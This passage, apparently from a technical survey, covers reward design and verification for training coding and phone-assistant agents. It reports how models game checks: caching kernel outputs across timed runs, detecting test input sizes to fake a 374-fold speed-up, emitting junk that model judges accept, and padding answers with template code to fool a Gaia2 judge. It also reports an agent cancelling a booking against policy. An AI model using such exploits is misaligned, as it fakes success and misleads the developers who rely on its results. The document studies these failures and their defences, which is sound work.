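An agent can also write a kernel that reuses results. Timing programs usually run a kernel several times and average the measurements. If the input stays the same, the kernel can compute the answer once, store it and return it in later runs. Engineers often add untimed warm-up runs to get steadier measurements, but these make the exploit more effective because the kernel can store its answer before the timer starts. Using a new input for each timed run would prevent this.

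### From forbidden words to a model judge

Kevin's developers gave a reward of zero to attempts that broke their keyword rules. Such rules can check for the syntax of a custom kernel and for forbidden PyTorch functions. They take little computing power, but their results depend on how the agent writes its code. The invented counterfeit contains a Triton kernel but multiplies matrices with `@`, so a rule that checks for `torch.matmul` would miss it.

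CUDA-L1, which trained the much larger DeepSeek-V3 model in 2025, concentrated on fixing the timing. A good timer waits until the GPU has finished all its work, but that wouldn't change the measured time of the counterfeit, which really does take 5 milliseconds. Dai and colleagues criticise CUDA-L1 for training and testing its model on the same KernelBench tasks, which means its published results are not comparable with theirs.

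CUDA Agent also restricts the agent's environment. File permissions stop the agent from changing the test and timing scripts, and the agent cannot search the web. While the kernel runs, the system blocks calls to `torch.nn.functional`, a PyTorch module that contains many standard operations. This checks the program's behavior as well as its source code, so it can catch a fallback that a keyword rule would miss. But the `@` operator is not in that module, so the counterfeit earns 3, the highest reward, if nothing else blocks it.

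Woo and colleagues, who first published TritonRL in October 2025, added a check of whether the kernel does the work itself. A rule-based program looks for calls to Triton kernels and reliance on PyTorch. A model judge, Qwen3-235B, then reads the code for faults that the rules miss. The full reward for speed is

reward = valid × correct × min(speed-up, 2)

where "valid" is 1 only if the code passes both the rules and the judge. One rejected attempt was supposed to normalise data by its mean and variance. Its kernel loaded the numbers, squared them, discarded the squares and wrote the original numbers back. The invented counterfeit would also get zero, because it delegates the multiplication, copies its input and omits the ReLU.

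The GPT-5 project runs a static reachability test before its judge. The test starts at the main class and follows every name the class refers to, without running the code. If this never leads to a custom kernel, the reward is zero. The test catches a kernel that nothing calls, but it doesn't check whether a kernel does anything useful. It would also pass the fallback whose optimised branch never ran, because the kernel's name appears in that branch.

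Attempts that pass the reachability test go to GPT-5, which judges them using a list of known hacks. It can also label a hack "unknown" if it isn't on the list. The counterfeit passes the reachability test because the program does call the copying kernel, but the judge should recognise the copy. However, the policy is also a version of GPT-5, so the judge may share its blind spots.

### How much the judges helped

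Neither project reports a training run without the judge, so their results don't isolate its effect. Tehrani and colleagues compare different training data and tools, but don't report how many hacks the reachability test and the judge each caught.

Woo and colleagues come closer by scoring several models with and without the validity check, which combines the rules and the judge. They compare their model with AutoTriton, which trained on a correctness reward and a check of Triton syntax. The figures show the percentage of tasks with at least one correct kernel in ten tries:

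| Model | Single operations, without → with check | Chains of operations, without → with check |
|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 87 → 57 | 94 → 1 |
| TritonRL before reinforcement learning | 60 → 54 | 67 → 13 |
| TritonRL after reinforcement learning | 81 → 78 | 77 → 23 |

AutoTriton's training seems to have encouraged delegation. On chains of operations, its starting model produced valid code for 49% of the tasks, but AutoTriton did so for only 11%. Woo and colleagues trained the same starting model with their own method and reached 86%. This suggests that the validity check helped, but the two projects also used different training examples and reward formulas.

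TritonRL still relied on PyTorch for many of the chains. Reinforcement learning produced more genuine kernels but did not narrow the 54-point gap between its scores with and without the check, perhaps because this version trained only on single operations. A second version, which first learned from a different model's examples, had a gap of 12 points before reinforcement learning and 7 after. A model's training before reinforcement learning may therefore matter as much as the gate.

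These figures have the same weakness as the Qwen team's "clean" success rates, because the check that defines valid code also supplied the training reward. Woo and colleagues don't report how often their judge is wrong.

The judge is also stricter than the task. The evaluation prompt lets the model replace some PyTorch operations and leave others unchanged, but the judge's instructions forbid delegating any part of the core computation. A model could follow the prompt by keeping PyTorch's fast matrix multiplication and combining the remaining steps in one new kernel, and the judge would count this as cheating. Some of the solutions to chains of operations that the judge marked invalid are therefore probably reasonable. The judge's instructions also require a kernel to address a known bottleneck and use the GPU efficiently. An inefficient kernel that doesn't cheat could fail these requirements,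 which concern quality more than cheating.

### Corrected baselines and hidden inputs

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how many reported improvements would remain under better measurement. Seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each wrote five kernels per task, and the fastest correct one counted. The researchers changed the standard test in two ways and did not train any model against it.

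One correction is to the baseline. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a mode called TF32, which speeds up matrix multiplication with little loss of accuracy. The standard KernelBench baseline leaves it off, so a kernel that uses TF32 gets credit for a speedup that PyTorch users could already get with one line of code.

The second change tests each kernel on hidden inputs. Besides the original numbers between 0 and 1, the test uses the same numbers multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. A kernel that fails on any set counts as incorrect. The input sizes stay the same because GPU programmers legitimately tune a kernel to a particular size.

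The negative inputs exposed the most failures. In a task that consisted only of ReLU, GPT-5.5 wrote a program that checked whether the input had the test's exact dimensions, 4,096 by 393,216. If it did, the program returned the input unchanged, which is correct when every number is positive. For any other size, it ran a real kernel. The standard test measured a 374-fold speed-up. CUDA Agent's correctness check follows the original KernelBench procedure of trying five random inputs, so it would have accepted this program.

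With both corrections, GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88. None of the models was faster than PyTorch on average, though GPT-5.5 still beat it on 53% of the tasks. For chains of operations, the new baseline lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. The hidden inputs had a larger effect on single operations, where they lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new baseline then lowered it to 0.90. Overall, the unfair baseline accounted for more of the apparent improvement than cheating did.

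The invented counterfeit fails on the negative inputs because it omits the ReLU, which would have turned the results into zeros. Suppose the agent puts the ReLU back and the program still takes 5 milliseconds. The program is now correct, but the original routine also takes 5 milliseconds with TF32 switched on, so the speed-up falls from 2 to 1.

Despite these results, models can sometimes write fast kernels. GPT-5.5 averaged a 1.63x speed-up on chains of operations in BF16, a lower-precision number format in which PyTorch already uses the faster hardware by default. In one case it left the matrix multiplication to NVIDIA's library and combined the remaining steps in its own kernel, which made the whole routine 1.7 times as fast. The TritonRL judge would probably have rejected that solution for delegating the multiplication.

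The correctness tolerance can also change how fast a model's kernels appear to be. When Zhang and colleagues made it ten times stricter, the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speed-up rose from 0.90 to 1.25 because the stricter test removed many slow kernels from the average. Many of those kernels failed only because they added numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the rounding.

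Three tasks had a fault that no set of inputs could reveal. Their chains of operations always produced zero. GPT-5.5 detected this and returned zeros, for speed-ups of 71, 34 and 235 times. Its answers were correct, so the researchers removed the tasks.

### What two judges found in the survivors

Zhang and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 inspect 453 kernels that had passed the hidden tests and still beat the corrected baseline. Both judges cleared 405 and both flagged 6. GPT-5.5 alone flagged another 34, and Claude alone flagged 8.

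The judges agreed on 90.7% of the kernels, but judges who flagged kernels at random at the same rates would have agreed on 88.6%, because nearly all the kernels looked legitimate to both. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.18. Of the 48 kernels that at least one judge flagged, both flagged one in eight.

The researchers reviewed the six kernels that both judges had flagged and decided that four were genuine hacks, or 0.9% of the total. The other two were tuned to a fixed input size, which is normal practice. This count leaves out faults that only one judge flagged. According to Zhang and colleagues, the eight kernels that only Claude flagged used incorrect algebra whose results happened to stay within the tolerance. Adding these to the four hacks gives at least 12 faulty kernels, or 2.6%. GPT-5.5 alone flagged another 34, mostly over unusual inputs, such as values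 that are not valid numbers, and whether those count as errors is debatable.

One of the four "genuine hacks" is debatable too. The task was to compute the running product of a long row of numbers. GPT-5.5's kernel stopped as soon as the product became exactly zero and filled in zeros for the rest. Claude objected that this would give wrong answers for numbers of 1 or more, but the kernel stopped early only if the product had already reached zero. The shortcut is therefore correct unless a later number in the row is infinite or invalid.

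The test can't detect a speed-up that depends on the data, because the hidden inputs check only correctness and all the timing uses the original inputs. Those inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, which shrink the product to zero within about 150 steps of a row of 32,768, so the kernel skips nearly all the work. It would gain much less on numbers close to 1.

Another of the four looks more like a bug than a hack. A kernel by Kimi K2.6 matched each label with a row of data when it should have used a column. The data had about a billion random values, so the averages were almost the same either way.

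For the four kernels, the researchers removed the test inputs and exact sizes from the prompt and asked the models to try again. None of the new kernels repeated the fault. Hiding that information throughout training might prevent similar shortcuts, but would make it harder for the agent to tune a kernel to its intended size. One kernel that both judges had flagged was 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch, partly because it assumed exactly 64 channels, the number the task specified.

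Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could anticipate their four fixed sets of inputs. A policy trained against them could learn shortcuts that work on all four. They suggest having a model read each kernel and write inputs to expose that kernel's assumptions, much as Yao and colleagues do for ordinary software.

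## Learned scores that rank attempts within the passed and failed groups

Measured speed can rank correct GPU kernels, but most bug fixes have no such measure, so all passing patches earn one reward and all failing patches another. GRPO trains on differences in reward between attempts at the same task, so a group whose attempts all pass or all fail provides no training signal. Such groups are common on hard tasks. With eight attempts per group, a policy that succeeds 5% of the time will fail every attempt in about 66% of groups (0.95⁸). *AgentV-RL* (2026) drops these groups when training models to check answers, but this wastes completed attempts, and a software agent's attempt can take dozens of model calls and commands.

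Some failed attempts are better than others. One agent may find the faulty function and fix half the bug, while another never opens the right file. A reward model can score these attempts differently, and the test result can limit how much the scores affect the reward.

### How HERO rescales the scores

The method that outscored plain weighted sums in the comparison described earlier is HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization). Tao and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

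A checker first sorts the attempts at a problem into passed and failed. Let s be the reward model's score for an attempt, and let min and max be the lowest and highest scores among attempts with the same verdict. The attempt's position between them is

u = (s − min) / (max − min)

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The reward is then

- failed: −α + 2αu
- passed: (1 − β) + 2βu

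Failed attempts receive rewards between −α and α, and passed attempts receive rewards between 1 − β and 1 + β. Tao and colleagues set both constants to 0.05 when the training problems had easily checked answers and to 0.1 otherwise. A pass always outranks a failure if α + β is less than 1.

Suppose two of four attempts pass, with α = β = 0.05. The last column shows the advantages if the learned score were the whole reward:

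| Attempt | Verdict | Learned score | HERO reward | HERO advantage | Advantage from the learned score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passed | 0.90 | 1.05 | +1.09 | +0.80 |
| B | Passed | 0.20 | 0.95 | +0.90 | −1.70 |
| C | Failed | 0.85 | 0.05 | −0.90 | +0.63 |
| D | Failed | 0.75 | −0.05 | −1.09 | +0.27 |

The checker alone would give each pass an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, so HERO changes each advantage by only about a tenth. B stays well ahead of C even though the reward model scored C much higher. The rescaling also removes the size of the differences here. A and B differ by 0.70 and C and D by only 0.10, but each pair ends up at opposite ends of its band. With more than two attempts in a band, those in the middle keep their relative spacing.

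Most of the spread in rewards comes from the gap between passes and failures, which leaves little contrast among the passes. *SLIC* (2026), which trains small models to tune analogue circuits, avoids this by calculating one advantage for whether a design is valid and another for how well it performs among the measured designs, then combining them. Simply adding the two would give A +2 and B 0. The ranking would count for much more, but B would get no credit for passing. That is easier to accept in *SLIC*, where a circuit simulator measures performance, than with a learned score that may be wrong about B.

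HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely, which Tao and colleagues treat as a sign of difficulty. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores for one problem and σ̄ its running average over training. The weight is

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + e^(−k(σ − σ̄)))

The paper's main text gives the constants as w_min = 0.5, w_max = 2 and k = 5, while its appendix gives 0.4, 3 and 6. In the example, σ is 0.28. If the running average is 0.20, the main-text constants give a weight of about 1.4, and the four rewards become 1.47, 1.33, 0.07 and −0.07.

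Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels any factor they all share. The weight can therefore matter only if it multiplies the advantages instead, or if training skips that division. The paper calls the step "advantage reweighting", so the team probably applied the weight to the advantages.

### Results in mathematics

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of 2,000 mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem. They compared HERO with the checker alone and with the reward model alone, a 7-billion-parameter model called AceMath. The figures are average scores on four test sets with easily checked answers and on two with answers that are hard to check, which GPT-4o graded:

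| Training problems | Tests | Reward model only | Checker only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO had the best average every time, though its lead was small when the training problems were hard to check. With a second model, OctoThinker-8B, HERO beat the better of the two alternatives by 2.0 to 5.6 points.

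Some of the gain may come from correcting the checker's mistakes. In a test on 750 answers to hard-to-check problems, one of the rule-based checkers accepted no wrong answers but rejected 31.6% of the right ones. Some "failed" attempts were therefore correct, and ranking the failures lets a reward model give those more credit. Using a language model as the checker can also reduce these mistakes. When Tao and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge each answer right or wrong and used its verdicts as the reward, training on the mixed problems came within 0.8 points of HERO on both averages. When they trained on the easily checked problems, HERO led by almost 4 points.

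They also turned each band on and off, training on the easily checked problems. The scores for hard-to-check answers here come from only one of the two test sets:

| Bands with learned scores | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Passed only | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| Failed only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| Both | 62.0 | 73.2 |

Ranking the failures helped more than ranking the passes. Removing the extra weight for difficult problems from the full method lowered its scores to 60.8 and 69.4. Widening both bands from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered them to 59.4 and 68.6, but on mixed training problems a value of 0.1 worked best. Using a reward model about ten times as large did not clearly improve results. The hard-to-check set has 250 problems, so a difference of 4 points is about ten problems.

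All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where an attempt is a single written solution. Tao and colleagues chose mathematics because it has precise checkers, and they don't claim that the method works for open-ended tasks. None of their experiments involves an agent using tools.

### Groups in which every attempt fails

HERO's narrow bands, like a small weight in a weighted sum, limit the learned score's influence only in groups with both passes and failures. If A and B had also failed with the same learned scores, the advantages would be +0.80, −1.70, +0.63 and +0.27, as in the last column of the worked example, and GRPO would reinforce three failed attempts. In such groups, HERO amounts to training on the reward model alone, and changing α has no effect.

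When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-check problems with only the reward model, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, then almost to zero by step 150. The reward-model scores in the results table are much higher, so they presumably come from before the collapse. HERO's scores show no such collapse, probably because groups containing both passed and failed attempts kept training the policy towards correct answers. That protection would be weaker on tasks where passes are very rare.

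The team also measured how often the reward model ranked a correct answer above a wrong one for the same problem. This measure, the AUC, is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones. The mean was 0.79 and the median 0.92. But HERO uses the reward model only to rank attempts with the same checker verdict. The AUC doesn't measure that ability, and a model that is good at separating right answers from wrong ones can still be poor at deciding which of two wrong answers is closer to correct.

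### SWE-RM: a learned score for software agents

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) combined tests with a learned score to train an agent that fixes software bugs. They collected more than 400,000 trajectories from two Qwen coding models and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept about 100,000 usable ones. They ran the tests to label each trajectory as resolved or unresolved, then trained a 30-billion-parameter model to read the whole trajectory and the final patch and answer YES or NO. The score, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the probability of YES divided by the sum of the probabilities of YES and NO.

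Agents' trajectories are long. In one comparison, a reward model limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of the trajectories, while one limited to 128,000 could score 99.5%. SWE-RM accepts up to 256,000 tokens.

Because its labels come from tests, SWE-RM learns to predict test results, including wrong ones. A patch that passed because its tests were too lenient counts as a positive example. The team removed tasks that no attempt had solved, which should exclude many with unfair tests. They also argue that a large and varied collection lets the model learn a less noisy idea of correctness than any single set of tests provides, but they don't have people review cases where the score and the tests disagree to check this.

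During reinforcement learning, the reward is

- issue resolved: 1 + score
- attempt unfinished: −0.5 + score
- any other failure: score

Unlike HERO, this formula does not rescale the score within each group. Its bands are ten times as wide as HERO's narrowest, and they meet at a reward of 1. Apart from the penalty for unfinished work, the reward is a sum that weights the tests and the score equally. The four attempts in the example would receive rewards of 1.90, 1.20, 0.85 and 0.75, with advantages of +1.61, +0.06, −0.72 and −0.94.

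B passes the tests but gets almost no reinforcement. This helps if B is a brittle workaround that passed because the tests were lenient, and hurts if B is a good fix that the reward model scored too low. HERO's narrow bands limit how much a low score can reduce the reward for any passing attempt, whether it is a good fix, a workaround, or a pass obtained by tampering.

An equal weighting did poorly in Tao and colleagues' mathematics experiments. The scale of the scores may explain why this result differed from SWE-RM's. SWE-RM's score cannot exceed 1, but AceMath's average score rose above 40 in training, so it could easily have outweighed a checker's verdict of 0 or 1 unless the team scaled the scores down before adding them.

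Shum and colleagues used each kind of reward to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen agent. On SWE-bench Verified, the combined reward reached 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. That is 15 of the 500 tasks, with one attempt at each, so chance could account for some of it. The combined reward also did best on four other benchmarks:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
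|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| A poorly calibrated reward model only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

With SWE-RM alone, the agent improved quickly at first but less in later stages. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, likewise recommends supplementing tests with preference rewards and other indirect signals when feedback is sparse, but not replacing the tests. Shum and colleagues did not test the score on failed attempts only, or try narrower bands, so we can't tell from their results which part of the combined reward helped.

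### Choosing the best attempt and training on every score

Developers also use reward models to pick one answer from several. By choosing from 32 attempts per task, SWE-RM raised Qwen3-Coder-Max's score on SWE-bench Verified from 67.0% to 74.6%. However, the reward model that selects best may not give the best training reward.

Shum and colleagues found that two early reward models improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but had different effects when used to train policies. One gave steady improvement, while the other made training unstable until it collapsed.

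In the worked example, A, which passed, has the highest learned score, 0.90, so the reward model selects correctly. But B, which also passed, has the lowest score, and training on these scores alone would discourage B more than any other attempt and reinforce both failures. B's low score affects training because training uses every score, whereas selection depends only on which attempt scores highest.

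The two reward models differed on two other measures, the first of which is discrimination, measured by AUC. In the example, the AUC is 0.5, no better than chance, because A outscores both failures and B outscores neither. The reward model that gave the better training signal had an AUC 0.095 higher than the other's.

The second measure is calibration. A score is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the attempts that score about 0.9 pass. To measure the error, the team sorted attempts into ten ranges of scores, took the gap between the average score and the pass rate in each, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to ranges with more attempts. The better training signal had a third of the other's error.

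Reward models can differ greatly in calibration yet perform similarly at selecting the best attempt. In one comparison, changing the ratio of passing to failing examples in the reward model's training data from 2:1 to 1:8 raised the calibration error from 0.080 to 0.349, but lowered the best-of-32 result with Qwen3-Coder-Flash only from 62.0% to 60.2%.

This is good evidence against choosing a training reward by its selection score alone, but weaker evidence about what to measure instead. The reward model that failed was worse on both measures and was trained on a less varied set of trajectories, so the comparison can't separate these causes. Shum and colleagues' mathematical argument that a calibrated score doesn't bias the policy's updates doesn't hold in general. If half of all attempts pass, a model that gives every attempt 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but provides no signal for improving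 the policy.

Poor calibration can be harmless when the learned score is the whole reward. Halving all four scores in the example would make them poorly calibrated, but GRPO would calculate the same advantages. Calibration matters more in the combined reward, where a score of 0.5 counts for half as much as passing the tests.

### Failures that look convincing

Attempt C failed the tests but scored 0.85. It may be a nearly finished repair, a correct one that the tests wrongly rejected, or a poor one with a sensible-looking search and a confident closing message. SWE-RM scores the whole trajectory, including what the agent wrote about its own work, so it could be misled in the same way as the people in *GAUGE* who gave high ratings to an agent that never finished a task. If every attempt fails and the policy can repeat whatever earned the high score, training will make that behavior more common.

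Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, tested within-group ranking on software agents with some protection against this. The policy itself, rather than a separate reward model, compares pairs of its own attempts that got the same test result. For failed attempts, it judges which made more useful progress. The comparison uses the original fix, which the policy can't access while working on the task, and a record of the agent's actions with its reasoning removed. A statistical model turns these preferences into scores. In the main version, failed attempts get a reward between −0.15 and 0.15, and every passing attempt gets 1.

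On SWE-bench Verified, this raised Qwen3-14B's average from 32.1% to 34.7% after 400 training steps, and Qwen3-32B's from 34.4% to 35.5% after 270. The smaller model also improved on SWE-bench-Live, from 6.33% to 8.11%. The standard deviations, up to 1.7 points on SWE-bench Verified, measure variation between repeated evaluations, not between training runs, so the larger model's gain could easily be noise.

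Random rewards of the same size did not produce the same gains, so the ranking itself was useful. Ranking only the failures gave the highest average of the versions tested, which agrees with Tao and colleagues' finding in mathematics. But Wu and colleagues used the original fix to guide the judge, and a judge without it might be easier to fool.

The training algorithm also affects how much harm a convincing failure can do. LOOP, one of two algorithms that Wu and colleagues describe, subtracts the average reward of the other attempts and does not divide by the standard deviation. If all four attempts in the example failed, A's HERO reward would give it an advantage of +0.04 under LOOP, compared with +0.80 under GRPO. Under LOOP, a narrow band therefore limits the learned score's influence, but the policy also learns less from good rankings.

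*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) suggests a way to check, before training, how a policy might exploit a model judge. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to produce occasional junk answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:", then trained it on mathematics with the judge's verdict as the only reward. For each kind of junk, they multiplied how often the policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the policy learned to exploit the judge, the kind with the highest product took hold first. The judge's false positive rate alone identified that kind in only 6 of those runs.

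A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it would be exploited. A judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while a related judge with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in one of three. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where few answers earn a reward and an accepted exploit gets about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on easy ones. The fine-tuning made the junk far more common than it would be naturally, and a policy without the fine-tuning learned no exploit within 300 steps.

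Under both HERO and SWE-RM, junk like this would rank below any correct answer, as long as the checker rejects it. But in a group with no correct answers, it would rank first if it outscored the other failures. Such groups are most common on hard problems, where ranking failures could also help most. Before training, a developer could sample failed attempts from the starting policy, read those with the highest learned scores, and look for features the policy could easily repeat.

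## Phone-assistant tasks: exact checks on actions, judged checks on messages

Bug fixes and GPU kernels are code that a program can run, whereas an assistant working in someone's phone apps sends emails, books taxis and changes calendar entries. A program can check that an email went to the right address, but judging whether it says the right thing usually takes a reader. Agents Research Environments (ARE), Meta's platform for building simulated worlds for agents, splits the checking of every agent action this way.

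*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built on ARE, with 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone that has twelve apps and 101 tools. Simulated time passes while the agent thinks, and messages from other people can arrive during a task. ARE's verifier returns a pass or a fail, which developers can use directly as a training reward.

### Comparing the agent's actions with a reference

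ARE divides tools into read tools, such as email search, and write tools, which change something. Sending the user a message counts as a write. For each scenario, human annotators record the smallest set of write actions that solves the task and note which actions depend on which. The verifier doesn't check reads, so the agent can make any number of them.

Whenever the agent reports back to the user, the verifier works through these steps:

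1. It counts the calls to each write tool. The counts must equal those in the reference, except that the released software allows one extra message to the user.
2. It takes the reference actions in order of dependency and looks for an unmatched agent action that uses the same tool.
3. A program compares the arguments that must be exact, such as the identifier of the email being answered.
4. If those agree, a model judge compares the free text. The judge is Llama 3.3 70B, and it sees the user's task, the reference text, the agent's text and guidelines for that tool.
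5. The verifier checks the order. Every action that this one depends on must already have a match earlier in the trajectory, while independent actions can come in any order.
6. If the reference specifies a delay of more than one second, the agent must act no more than 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

For each reference action, both the exact and judged checks must accept the match. If any reference action is unmatched, the whole attempt fails.

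Meta's *Judge System for Scenario Validation*, the documentation for the released software, includes an email that reminds John of a 2 pm meeting. In its sample settings, the recipient must be identical to the reference, and the judge handles the subject and body. The text must have the right content, a suitable tone and the user's signature, with no leftover placeholders. The verifier should treat variations on this task as follows:

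| What the agent does | Intended verdict | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|
| Reads ten old emails, then sends John a reworded reminder | Pass | The judge accepts the wording |
| Sends the reminder to a different John | Fail | Exact comparison of the recipient |
| Tells John the meeting is at 3 pm | Fail | The judge's check of the content |
| Signs the email "Your Name" | Fail | The check for placeholders |
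| Sends the reminder twice | Fail | The count of tool calls |
| Sends the reminder in a chat app | Fail | The count of tool calls |

The chat message might have served the user just as well. The verifier treats only one set of write actions as correct, so annotators have to word each task precisely enough to rule out alternatives.

Other benchmarks compare only the final state of the environment with a reference, so they would accept an agent that put a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrected it. ARE can reject that attempt because the correction adds extra calls. Froger and colleagues want this stricter check partly for safety, and it makes sense for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. It seems harsh for a calendar entry, since the reward would discourage an agent from fixing its mistake.

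The timing check measures speed as well as judgment. On the time-sensitive scenarios, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 0%, but 34.4% when the clock was stopped while it generated text. In training, the same decisions could therefore pass or fail depending on how fast the model's servers ran.

### How often the verifier agrees with people

Froger and colleagues had people label 450 trajectories, produced by agents running various models, as successes or failures. They compared the verifier with a judge-only baseline, in which the same Llama model received all the agent's actions and all the criteria in one prompt:

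| Measure | Judge-only baseline | ARE verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Precision | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.95 |

These figures imply that about 140 of the trajectories were successes. The judge alone would then have accepted about 100 of the 310 failures, and the ARE verifier only one or two. The baseline judge had the reference actions in its instructions, so it seems to have struggled mainly because it had to do all the counting, matching and comparing at once.

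Replacing Llama with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 lowered the ARE verifier's recall to 0.89 and its precision to 0.98. The prompts had been tuned for Llama, so the drop doesn't show that Llama is the better judge.

The 0.99 applies to the whole verifier. Many failed attempts presumably had the wrong number of calls or a wrong argument, and the program would have rejected those without using the judge. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the judge is when the decision depends on the judge alone.

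### A message full of code

In Gaia2's search tasks, the decision depends almost entirely on the judge. The agent looks through the apps to answer a question, and the only write action is the message with the answer. The program can confirm that the agent sent a message, but the judge has to decide whether the answer is right.

When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier as a training reward, the agent learned to exploit it by filling its messages with increasingly complex code. In one example, the task was to find the person with whom the user had the most scheduled events. The agent wrote that it could now count the events and announced its result, but it put a long series of nested template commands for comparing attendees in place of the name. The judge accepted the message even though it contained no answer and the verifier had given the judge the correct answer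 for comparison.

The agent had found a kind of text that Llama judged wrongly, without tampering with any test files or the judge's instructions. Stock openings and lone symbols fool judges in mathematics in much the same way. Because one judge scored all the search tasks, the trick could work on many of them.

The team fixed the verifier by adding a "style" check, which asks the judge one more question, the same for every task. *ARE* (2025), an earlier report on the platform, describes this as a check of the "global sanity" of the agent's messages. The sanity checker in the released software receives the agent's text and the task but not the reference answer, so it can reject a gibberish message regardless of the correct answer.

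According to Froger and colleagues, the style check stopped this exploit and prevented further reward hacking in later experiments. They give no hacking rates from before or after the repair. The style check also relies on a language model, and it looks for strange messages, so catching a fluent message with a wrong name would still depend on the original comparison.

A program could do part of that comparison. Annotators write search tasks to have short, easily checked answers, and Meta's software can already require a message to contain particular words. Requiring the correct name would have blocked the example above unless the name appeared in the code. On its own, this rule would reward an agent for listing every contact, so the judge would still have to reject answers that list extra names.

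### Testing the verifier with altered reference actions

Froger and colleagues also use the reference actions to test the verifier. They take a correct sequence and alter it in ways they know will either keep it correct or break it. They then submit both the original and the altered version and check that each verdict is right. They call these "unit" tests, after the small tests that programmers write for individual pieces of code.

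For the email to John, harmless alterations could be rewording the reminder or swapping its order with an unrelated calendar entry. Harmful ones might change the recipient, move the meeting to 3 pm or send a confirmation before the event it confirms. The Qwen team applies the same idea on a smaller scale by requiring a test script to fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code.

These tests are quick to run after every change to a prompt, but they catch only mistakes that somebody thought of. Altered reference sequences may also look very different from what an agent would do. Probably nobody would have written a test that replaces a name with a page of template commands before an agent tried it. Once developers find an exploit, though, they can keep it as a permanent test. Adversarial agents like those that Zhong and colleagues used on command-line tasks could search for more exploits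 before training begins.

### When evaluators disagree about the same episodes

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared checks on actions with judges on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. An agent talks to a customer played by another model, follows a written company policy and changes records in a database. Im ran 2,160 episodes on 90 airline and retail tasks and scored each in four ways:

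- The benchmark's native scoring compares the final database and the required actions with a reference.
- A model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the log of tool calls, without the reference or the policy.
- The same judge reads the policy as well.
- A "boundary evaluator" compares two facts without using a model: whether the task called for a write, and whether one occurred.

In one episode, the agent cancels a reservation at a customer's request even though the policy doesn't allow it, and the conversation ends politely. The judge passes the episode. Native scoring fails it because the database is wrong, and the boundary evaluator fails it because the agent wrote to the database when it shouldn't have.

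The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it scored an episode twice, but it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that native scoring failed, and failed only 17 that native scoring passed.

To find out which was right, two people labelled 120 episodes without seeing any of the scores. The table shows the results as percentages, weighted to represent all the episodes. "Wrongly passed" and "wrongly failed" refer to whether the agent handled the task correctly, and both are shares of all episodes. Im tested the newer GPT-5.6 Sol only on the labelled episodes:

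| Evaluator | Agreement on the task | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Agreement on whether the write was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 81.8 | 7.0 | 11.2 | 75.8 |
| Boundary evaluator | 76.6 | 21.6 | 1.9 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58.4 | 39.9 | 1.8 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 62.2 | 37.8 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58.0 | 0.0 | 42.0 | 55.7 |

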